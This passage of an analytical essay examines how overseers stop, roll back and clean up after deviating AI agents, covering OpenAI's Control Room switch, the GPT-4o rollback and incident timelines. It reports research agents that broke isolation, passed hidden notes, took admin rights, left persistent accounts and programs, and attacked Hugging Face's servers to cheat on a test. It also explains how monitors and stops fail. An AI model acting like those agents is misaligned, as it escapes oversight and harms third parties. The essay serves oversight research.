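A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much one deviation reveals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model version has a fault in its weights. Copies of a faulty version deviate 20 percent of the time. Copies of a sound version deviate 0.1 percent of the time, because of something unusual in their instructions. An overseer picks one copy at random and finds that it has deviated. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the version is faulty is now

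(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.96.

The chance that any other copy deviates has risen from 2 percent to 19 percent. So the overseer can be almost certain that something is wrong with the model and still expect about four out of five of its copies to behave.

The result depends heavily on how often copies of a sound version deviate. If users trick them into deviating 5 percent of the time, the same observation raises the chance that the version is faulty to only 31 percent. The chance that another copy deviates rises from 6.5 percent to just under 10 percent.

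It also matters that the overseer picked the copy at random. With ten thousand copies running, a sound version would produce about ten deviations and a faulty one about two thousand, so an overseer who hears only that some copy has deviated learns almost nothing about which version is running. If there is time, the overseer should therefore check a random sample of the other copies before drawing conclusions about the model.

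The developer can also give fresh copies the same instructions and history as the copy that deviated and count how many do the same thing, a test the police could never run on a crowd. It can then change the instructions, or substitute an earlier version of the weights, to see which change affects the result. If the instructions cause the fault, withdrawing the model would be the wrong remedy. Different models can also share a fault, and then withdrawing one would not be enough.

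### Precaution and punishment

Whether a 19 percent chance of deviation is enough to justify stopping a copy depends on why the overseer wants to stop it. It may be plenty if the aim is precaution. Health authorities have quarantined whole ships when most of the people on board were well, because they couldn't tell in time who was infected. A precaution requires evidence of a continuing danger that outweighs what people lose through the measure, but it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. It also has to be no broader or longer than necessary.

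Punishment for fault requires much more, because whoever is punished must have done the act and be to blame for it. A copy with an 81 percent chance of having done nothing doesn't meet the first condition. Abbott and Sarch (2019) separate the reasons for punishing AI from the limits that retributive justice places on punishment. Even a useful punishment can therefore be unjust. To justify punishing every copy, one would have to show that the copies form a single agent, like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds, and having the same weights doesn't establish that.

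Deterrence is the third justification, and the one Arbel and colleagues rely on. It works only if the agents learn of the sanction and adjust their behaviour. An instance that has been shut down can do neither, and a new instance won't know what happened to earlier ones unless the developer trains it on the event or someone tells it. For present models, the case for stopping every copy therefore rests mainly on precaution. The overseer is removing a hazard, and calling the model an "offender" gives no further reason to do so.

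An overseer who stops the copies as a precaution can act on fairly weak evidence if the interruption is short, but needs better evidence the longer it lasts. Once developers have found and repaired the fault, the stoppage is no longer justified as a precaution, however serious the original incident was. A punishment might reasonably continue after the repair.

Shutting down all the copies as a precaution also avoids most of the objection about innocent copies, as long as the shutdown doesn't harm them. Some people think it might. If an instance has interests of its own, pausing it is very different from deleting it. A developer can store an instance's history with the weights and resume from the same point later, so a pause only takes away time. Deleting the history ends the instance permanently, even if the developer keeps the weights. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*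 (2022), Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Arbel and colleagues point out that this achieves its purpose only if the weights are the right unit to preserve. If each conversation or group of agents is a separate agent with its own goals, keeping the weights doesn't preserve it. Under their own scheme, the A-corp has to survive, along with its property and commitments.

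The opposing view is that a model's instances have no interests, and that people who want to spare them mistake a program's output for a life. On this view, the only innocent parties harmed by a shutdown are the people who depend on the service. Both sides can still agree to pause the instances first, because pausing stops the danger as quickly as deletion and keeps the histories that investigators need to find out what went wrong. They would disagree later about whether to pay to store instances that nobody intends to run again.

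### What regulators did with driverless cars

Regulators have already had to decide whether to stop a whole fleet because of what one machine did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

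On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Two days later, Cruise also halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where the order had no force. In November it recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software that decides what to do after a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

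Almost none of those cars had ever injured anybody. Stopping them was justified because they ran the same software and would probably have done the same thing in the same rare situation. The measure was also narrower than a ban, since Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel. But the department also gave a reason based on fault, accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. That accusation was against the company and its staff, who could be to blame in a way that the cars could not. The cars got their new software, but the business never recovered, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

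In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils, but Waymo declined. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 cars for a software fault, though it had already sent them an update in November. Cars in Austin kept passing stopped buses after the update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

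A fleet-wide measure can reach every car and still fail if the engineers have misunderstood the fault. The recall left the cars on the road, so its success depended entirely on the repair. Cruise's suspension kept its cars from dragging anyone, whether or not the fault was understood. The Austin district was in effect asking for a suspension during certain hours until Waymo could show that its repair worked.

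By contrast, a ticket for a human driver affects only that driver. If a police officer tickets a woman for passing a school bus, nobody proposes to take other drivers off the road, because her mistake is little evidence about how they drive. But she remembers the ticket, and according to the Austin district's police, about 98 percent of drivers who get one such ticket never get another. A ticket for one Waymo car has no effect on that car or any other until engineers change the software. Since July 2026, California police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send a notice to its manufacturer, the only party that can correct all the cars at once.

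## How does one shutdown or rollback reach every copy on a developer's servers?

Each copy of a language model needs the developer's servers for its next step, so the developer doesn't have to send anything to the copies to shut them down or roll them back, whereas engineers have to send new software to every driverless car before a repair takes effect.

The program that surrounds an agent may run on a customer's laptop or in a bank's data centre while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The program keeps the history of the task. To take a step, it sends the history to one of those servers and gets back a continuation, such as a command to test some code. It carries out the command, adds the result to the history and sends the longer history back. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times in an hour's work.

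Between requests, the model does no work for an agent. If the server refuses the next request, the agent's program can try again or report an error, but it has no new instructions to carry out. An overseer who refuses every request for a model therefore halts every agent that depends on it, wherever the agent's program runs.

This kind of stop doesn't rely on the agents' cooperation. An agent can't interfere with the refusal unless it has broken into the developer's systems. But in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

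Refusing every request at once may also be harder than it sounds, because a popular model runs on many servers, and each group of them holds its own copy of the weights. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports experts' warning that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to avoid single points of failure. Switching off one machine sends its requests to another. A developer that wants a single off switch has to build one, by making all the servers depend on the same source of permission.

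### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced such a switch for its research computers, called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes three components. The first is the research job, such as a training experiment or a test of a new model. The second is the inference engine, the software that runs the weights and produces output. The third is Control Room, which keeps a central record of which jobs are allowed to continue.

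A new job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. The job attaches its number to every request for output, and the engine checks with Control Room before answering. To stop the job, a person or an automatic monitor tells Control Room to mark the number as stopped, and the engine refuses further requests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own program keeps running and can keep sending requests, but gets no more output.

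OpenAI put the control in the engine because researchers write the jobs' programs and often change them. A stop that relied on each program could fail in any that was badly written. The engines have far fewer versions of the relevant code, so the company has less to check.

Output stops within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores the central service's recent answers so that the engines don't have to send it every request. An engine may therefore keep using a permission briefly after Control Room withdraws it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

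Control Room also fails closed, which means that the engines reject all requests if they can't reach it. If jobs could continue during a fault, anyone able to disable Control Room could also disable the stop. The drawback is that an ordinary breakdown can halt research that has nothing wrong with it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule covered only research on OpenAI's most advanced models when the company announced the system, and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which protects the toy model's r, the share of copies that a stop reaches.

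Here, the overseer stops agents by job rather than by model. If a thousand agents belong to one job, a single instruction stops them all, even if they use several models. If they are spread over twenty jobs, the overseer needs twenty instructions, or one that covers a list of jobs. That is still manageable if someone knows which jobs they are.

Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other commercial products. OpenAI says its public models run on more centralised machinery, which already has systems for taking a model out of service. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own and applies only to research jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent test of the system's performance. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

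OpenAI also has a much narrower control for agents that customers build on its models. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block a single conversation. Other conversations with the same model continue, so a fault that appears in ten thousand conversations must be detected and blocked ten thousand times. Software can do that quickly, unless the monitor is unable to detect the fault in any of them. The review also happens after the fact, so an agent may have completed an action before the monitor flags it. The documentation warns that a block doesn't undo earlier actions.

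### Time to detect, decide and stop

Seven weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had been much slower. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, although it wasn't supposed to have internet access. By OpenAI's account, which Stan summarises, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, and that it paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

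If the run had contained 1,000 agents, all misbehaving, they would have done 2,500 agent-hours (one agent-hour is one agent working for one hour) of work in two and a half hours. In 35 seconds, they would have done just under 10 agent-hours.

The second figure grows with the number of agents, but the 35 seconds stay the same. If a staff member had to stop the thousand agents one at a time, at one minute each, the last would run for nearly 17 hours, and together the agents would do about 8,300 agent-hours of work. With ten times as many agents, stopping them individually would allow a hundred times as much work, while using the switch would allow only ten times as much.

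However, comparing 2,500 with 10 makes Control Room look better than it should, because its 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to stop the job. The two and a half hours began with the alert and included the time taken to decide. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the failure of the automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". OpenAI hasn't said how much of the delay came from confusion and how much from ending the run.

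The table divides the time for the imagined 1,000 agents into its three parts. It assumes the same 12 minutes before the alert and a stop that works in 35 seconds.

| When the decision comes | Agent-hours before the alert | From alert to decision | From decision to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately, by the monitor | 200 | 0 | 10 | 210 |
| When staff acknowledge the alert | 200 | 50 | 10 | 260 |
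| Two and a half hours after the alert | 200 | 2,500 | 10 | 2,710 |

A faster switch does not change the third row. If the overseer decides promptly, most of the remaining agent-hours come before the alert, so cutting the 35 seconds to zero would save much less than halving the time to detect. Agent-hours are also only a rough measure of harm, because an agent may do all its damage in the first minute and then spend two hours on something harmless.

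Letting the monitor pause the job automatically gives the shortest total delay, but monitors raise false alarms. Suppose each alert pauses the job for 15 minutes while a person investigates. A false alarm then wastes 250 agent-hours of useful work, while a justified alert prevents almost 2,500 agent-hours of misconduct if the alternative is a delay like the one in September. Even if an hour of misconduct were no worse than an hour of lost work, automatic pauses would do more good than harm as long as more than about one alert in eleven was justified. If misconduct is ten times as bad, one in a hundred is enough. Both thresholds assume that jobs can resume after a pause without losing earlier work.

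### What each measure reaches

Stopping the model's output is the broadest measure an overseer can take against a group of agents. Other measures leave the model running but restrict what it can do, or replace it with a different version.

| Measure | Which agents it affects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | All that get output from the model on the overseer's servers | Whatever the agents have already done or set going |
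| Pausing tool use | All that use the tool, whichever model they run on | The model's output and any other tools |
| Withdrawing credentials | All that use those passwords or keys | Agents that have other credentials |
| Rollback | All that use the service whose weights the developer replaces | Dated versions that customers have chosen, and older faults |
| Retraining | All that run on the new weights, once these are in service | The old weights wherever they still run |

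A model whose tool use is paused can still give bad advice, but it can't run code or reach the internet, so it can't break into anything by itself. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. A single decision was enough to stop these runs. The company fairly soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely continue, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research.

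Withdrawing credentials is more precise than a shutdown. Cancelling an agent's password for a payroll system, for example, keeps the agent out of that system without affecting its other work. It also blocks any other agent that shares the password, including one that runs on a different company's model. But if a thousand agents each have their own credentials, someone has to cancel each set separately, unless one authority issued them all and can revoke them together. An overseer might also not know about credentials that an agent obtained for itself.

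When a developer restricts one model, most of the computing power it used can move to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI moved the model later released as GPT-6 Astra into more secure environments because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web reports that the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while other classes received 17.2 percent more. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI wanted this shift, since the other models didn't require the same precautions. If all its models had shared the problem, the restriction would mostly have moved the work from one faulty model to another.

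Retraining is the slowest measure, but it is the only one in the table meant to remove the fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work on its own for long periods, that took actions its users hadn't authorised. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. After finding that the model got worse at remembering its instructions in long runs, the company trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks a whole run instead of one action at a time.

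Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught much more of the misconduct than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always attempt the same thing in a replay, so a clean result may be partly luck. When the company published its account in July 2026, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

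### Rolling back GPT-4o

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model happened in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had begun releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

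OpenAI watched how people used the update for two days and by Sunday was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT puts before each conversation. This quickly removed much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April, the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a 29 April post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

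A rollback takes longer than a shutdown because the service has to keep running while the weights change. Servers have to load the earlier version and take over the traffic in stages. Conversations can continue after the change because their histories are stored separately from the weights, in which case the earlier version continues from text that the faulty version wrote.

The rollback didn't affect everyone who used a model called GPT-4o. Programmers who build products on OpenAI's models can choose a general name, which may refer to different weights after an update, or a dated one, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which always refers to the same weights. As of July 2025, OpenAI's reference guide for programmers recommended using a dated version for consistent behaviour, because the same instructions can work differently in the next version. A company whose product used the dated August 2024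 version never received the April update, so the rollback didn't change its product.

The same arrangement can also make an overseer's job harder. If the August 2024 version had contained the fault, replacing the weights behind ChatGPT would not have removed it for customers who had chosen that version by date. OpenAI would have had to withdraw the dated version too, and those customers would have had to move their products to weights they hadn't tested. A developer that keeps several versions in service has to know which ones are faulty and stop each of those separately.

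A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and finding that out can be harder than switching the weights. In the GPT-4o case, the fault came with the update. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The previous version had been trained without those changes, and millions of people had used it without the same complaints. A rollback would not have removed a fault from an earlier stage of training that both versions shared.

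OpenAI's tests would not have settled the question at the time, because none of those it ran before a release measured flattery. The results of its other tests were generally good. A few expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in a small trial liked it.

Rare faults take many test runs to find. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, the chance that n independent runs show no misconduct is 0.999^n, which falls below 5 percent only after about 3,000 runs. An overseer who runs an earlier version a hundred times and sees no misconduct has learned little, because a version with that fault would pass such a test about nine times out of ten. In an urgent case, it may be safer to shut the model down first and then look for a sound version.

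### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The order cited national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it.

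The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said it didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but the company complied. The case is useful evidence of how far a shutdown can reach, although it involved people misusing a model and nobody accused the copies of acting against their users' wishes.

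The order applied only to users who were foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them in real time. The only measure it could carry out at once was to suspend both models for everybody.

One customer's log gives an independent check on the timing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. He could still use the model in Anthropic's own apps at 9:01 that evening, and the script received its last answer just before 9:58. A minute later, more than four and a half hours after the order had arrived, it got an error message. The log doesn't separate the time Anthropic spent reading the order and deciding how to comply from the time it needed to switch the model off, but it shows that the cut-off itself took no more than about a minute for this one connection.

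The evidence that the suspension reached every user comes mainly from Anthropic. The company said on 12 June that it was removing access for all customers, and Bloomberg Government reported the next day that it had done so. Willison's log covers only one account. There are no reports of a customer keeping access, though a customer who did would have had little reason to say so.

As with OpenAI's research jobs, everyone lost access at the same time but regained it in stages. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to its own users the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

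According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company didn't roll Fable 5 back or withdraw it for good. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Like a change to the system prompt, a classifier protects every copy of a model without altering the weights, but only where the developer controls the route between the model and its users.

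The suspension also left Anthropic's other models running. The error message that ended Willison's access named Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement, and a program that could switch models automatically would have continued almost without interruption. Anthropic later tested Opus 4.8 on the weaknesses in Amazon's report and found that it could identify all of them, as could GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The order stopped every copy of Fable 5 that Anthropic served, but if those tests are right, the ability that had worried the government was still available in other models.

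## What survives when agents keep memory and other lasting state?

Shutting down a model stops its output, but it doesn't delete the files its agents have written or cancel the passwords they have collected. A later agent that finds them can continue the stopped agent's work.

Shutting down a model can leave behind four kinds of persistent state: stored text, access, processes and effects. Suppose an agent is fixing bugs in a payroll program when it starts doing forbidden things, and the overseer shuts down its model. The agent may have left a file of notes on what it tried and what worked (stored text). It may have created an account for itself in the payroll system (access), or scheduled a program that copies staff records to another server every night without the model's help (a process). It may also have already paid a thousand people the wrong salary (an effect).

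| What the agent leaves | After a shutdown | After a rollback | What else the overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text, such as notes and memory files | Remains, but does nothing until another model reads it | Remains, and the earlier version may read it | Find it and delete it or set it aside, along with any copies |
| Access, such as passwords, keys and accounts | Remains valid for anyone who has it | Remains valid, and the earlier version may find it | Cancel it at each service that accepts it |
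| Processes that run without the model | Keep running | Keep running | Find and stop them on each machine |
| Effects in the world | Remain | Remain | Repair the damage where possible and warn the people affected |

Neither measure ends any of the four. A shutdown only keeps the stopped agents from adding to them. For instance, a job stopped through Control Room leaves its own program running. The remaining work can also depend on other organisations. A company can cancel its own passwords in minutes, but if an agent has obtained a key to another organisation's service, the company has to ask that service to cancel the key.

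### Notes between isolated agents

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models in a research environment that gave each agent its own isolated workspace. The agents did share one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory, from which they could install programs without going onto the internet. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI dates the first file that an agent wrote to this store to 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database it needed left a note there asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents came across such notes the next day and began adding their own. They didn't have to break in, because OpenAI had given them all the same password. (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, puts the start at 7 May, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff.)

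OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store, created user accounts that would outlast their runs, and then installed add-ons that let them run commands on the store's server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff who responded traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other machines. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

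The monitoring had worked, at least in part, but the overseers failed to act on what they found. The chance that they do act is w in the toy model. Agents in a hacking test routinely produce suspicious traffic, which may be why nobody saw an emergency. The decision gave the agents eight more days with the store. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and the run continued. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It published that rule in August, less than a month before the training run that staff took two and a half hours to end.

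Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. The next day, staff found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons, took the store offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. They then set up a new, empty store, blocked the weaknesses they knew of and stopped giving new research runs the shared password. This fairly thorough clean-up dealt with the stored text, the access and the processes in the store, but left the models' weights unchanged.

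OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the first new agents started at about 21:00 UTC. Within 20 hours, agents were again leaving notes for each other, using a different method. Many of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes existed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the following days in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. They report that agents started at least two message boards on 8 July, and that the agent that started what became the main board didn't know about the other. More than 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of its first message.

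OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. By then, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

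Only a few percent of the agents ever used the board, but over 90 percent of the 533 that were on it before the attack began took part in the attack. The notes probably contributed, since through them each agent learned what the others had found and was offered a role. But the agents on the board mostly had tasks that no model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 22 percent of the test and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with these tasks had more reason to look for a way to cheat, even without the notes.

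The board also served as a memory for the agents that used it. Faults sometimes reset an agent's workspace and returned the agent to an earlier point in its task, but its messages stayed on the board, so some agents began keeping backups there. The agent that had started the board gave its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

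On 12 July, something close to a mass shutdown happened by accident. At about 01:30, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. By early that morning, all eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The stop sharply reduced activity, but the board and the stolen credentials were still there. On 13 July, some of the remaining agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's new store. Later, another group of agents found the board and adopted a method that the earlier agents had invented for proving who had written a message.

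Programs also outlasted the agents that started them. Some agents left small programs that reported to the board when scoring of their task began, by which time the agents could no longer act. Others installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new instructions.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Several agents then found that their keys no longer worked, and one posted a message saying so. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model inside OpenAI found key material that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to make themselves administrators again.

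In response to an alert that day, OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found among the agents' files. They learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in it announced on 16 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible for the break-in.

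Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff ended six groups of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they believed they had shut down the research model's whole family and locked away its weights, but on 29 July they found one more version and shut that down too. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Neither company's work could reverse the copying of private data.

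### Restoring the weights and the state together

The new notes of 8 July suggest that clearing stored state is not enough if training has already put the habit into the weights. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Agents had sometimes earned rewards after using means OpenAI hadn't intended, and the rewards made them more likely to use such means again. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea.

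The evidence suggests a trained habit but doesn't prove one. The agents in May started leaving notes without any earlier board to learn from, so another capable agent with an impossible task and a shared store might do the same. The agent behind the main July board first asked other agents for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the store, which looks more like working something out than following a habit. A better test would place a version of the model saved before May and a later version in identical empty environments, and count how many agents of each version start leaving notes.

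Instructions could suppress whatever tendency the weights contained. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems. The July agents had run without them.

The opposite problem arose on 19 July, when agents running on a different model used the left-over keys. If OpenAI had responded to the earlier misconduct only by replacing the research model's weights, the keys would still have been in the store, where the new model could have found them.

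A sound rollback therefore has to return both the weights and the stored state to a date before the contamination. If OpenAI had restored weights from April on 5 July but kept the old store, the earlier model could have read nearly eight weeks of notes. Instead, it replaced the store and kept the weights. Saved records of the agents' work from those weeks would also have to stay out of later training, because a new model could learn the habit from them.

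Choosing the date is the hard part. The first known message is from 12 May, but an agent had written a file to the store three weeks earlier, and investigators may find older traces elsewhere. The developer needs a date early enough to avoid restoring the fault but late enough to keep useful training. A developer that keeps regular copies of both weights and stored state can at least try several dates, as long as it tests each combination somewhere the agents can't leave anything new.

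### Undoing what an agent has done

Researchers have paid much less attention to undoing agents' actions than to expanding what agents can do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. The survey counts three things as rollback: correcting a stored fact, making up for a task that stopped halfway, and reversing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. The third is the rarest but matters most, because an overseer can't recover a payment by changing the agent's memory.

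Restoring an agent to a saved state can do new damage. Suppose an agent orders a payment and crashes before the bank confirms it. The overseer restores the agent to a point just before the order, and the agent orders the payment again. If the second order differs slightly from the first, the bank may treat it as new and pay twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem and several attempts to deal with it. One system, Planarian, records a reversing action for each change an agent makes on a remote service, and carries it out during a rollback. This works only where a reversing action exists and succeeds, which may be possible for a bank payment but not for a private file that strangers have downloaded.

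For that reason, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent can take them and putting stricter controls on those actions. It also recommends testing the whole recovery procedure in advance, including restoring memory and settings.

Ordinary mistakes and deviations call for different kinds of recovery. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier point together, but lets the agent keep information from the failed attempt. This makes sense when an agent has broken a program by accident and needs to avoid repeating the error. After a deviation, however, the overseer may want to remove that information.

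Cleaning an agent's memory is also difficult. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a single remembered item can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and stores shared by several agents, so deleting the original may not remove them. Anything the overseer misses can still influence agents, because they tend to trust what they find in memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that most of the agents it tested rarely examined stored information as carefully as new information from outside.

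A recovery test in *memorywire* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agents' memory, gives some idea of which clean-up methods work. The test begins with a memory store into which someone has put 30 harmful entries of five kinds. It then applies a clean-up method and measures three things: the share of harmful entries removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U), and how well the store resists the return of what was removed (R). The score is

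RC = [2EU / (E + U)] × R.

The fraction in brackets is the harmonic mean of E and U, which is low whenever either is low. Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the whole store scores zero because U is zero. If a method removed 80 percent of the harmful entries, kept 90 percent of the useful ones and had an R of 0.95, it would score about 0.80.

A record of where each entry came from helped most. Detectors that examined only the entries' content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because they look for known signs of attack and leaked secrets, while the harmful entries were plausible false statements. Results were worst for entries that mixed a harmful instruction with a true and useful fact from a trusted source. No automatic method removed any of these without also destroying the fact, so *memorywire* sets them aside for a person to judge.

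The test used only thirty planted entries, and it comes from a proposal that promotes a format that records origins. Still, mixed entries are probably a realistic problem. An agent's notes on the payroll program might describe the bug correctly in one line and recommend a forbidden shortcut in the next. Other methods try to weaken suspicious memories gradually. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) reports that groups of agents using such a method completed 92.96 percent of their tasks while receiving malicious information. The agents could still work, but the figure doesn't show whether every harmful memory was gone.

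### Cleaning up after many agents

The switch stops a thousand agents as easily as ten, but a thousand agents can leave far more behind. Suppose each agent hides one item in a different place, and the overseer has a 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all N items is 0.99^N, which is 90 percent for ten agents, 37 percent for a hundred, and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. With a thousand agents, the overseer is almost certain to miss something, by the same arithmetic that made it almost certain to catch at least one agent in the toy model.

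Having many deviating agents can therefore still make their work harder to undo, even when it no longer protects the agents themselves. How much harder depends on how many separate places the agents can write to. When OpenAI replaced its store on 6 July, it erased every note there at once, however many agents had contributed. If agents can write only to storage that the overseer can restore as a whole, cleaning up after a thousand is not much harder than cleaning up after ten. But the July agents also kept files on an outside company's service and on Hugging Face, where OpenAI couldn't simply restore an earlier copy.

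A central stop can still work when agents leave notes, because notes do nothing until a model reads them. An overseer that controls every model able to read the notes can keep those models off while it searches for them. Copies of a model carry information from one run to the next in their weights or in files, and a developer can replace both, whereas police cannot inspect or erase the memories that marchers take home. This argument is weaker for programs that are still running, for passwords that people could also use, and for notes on public websites, where another company's agents might read them.

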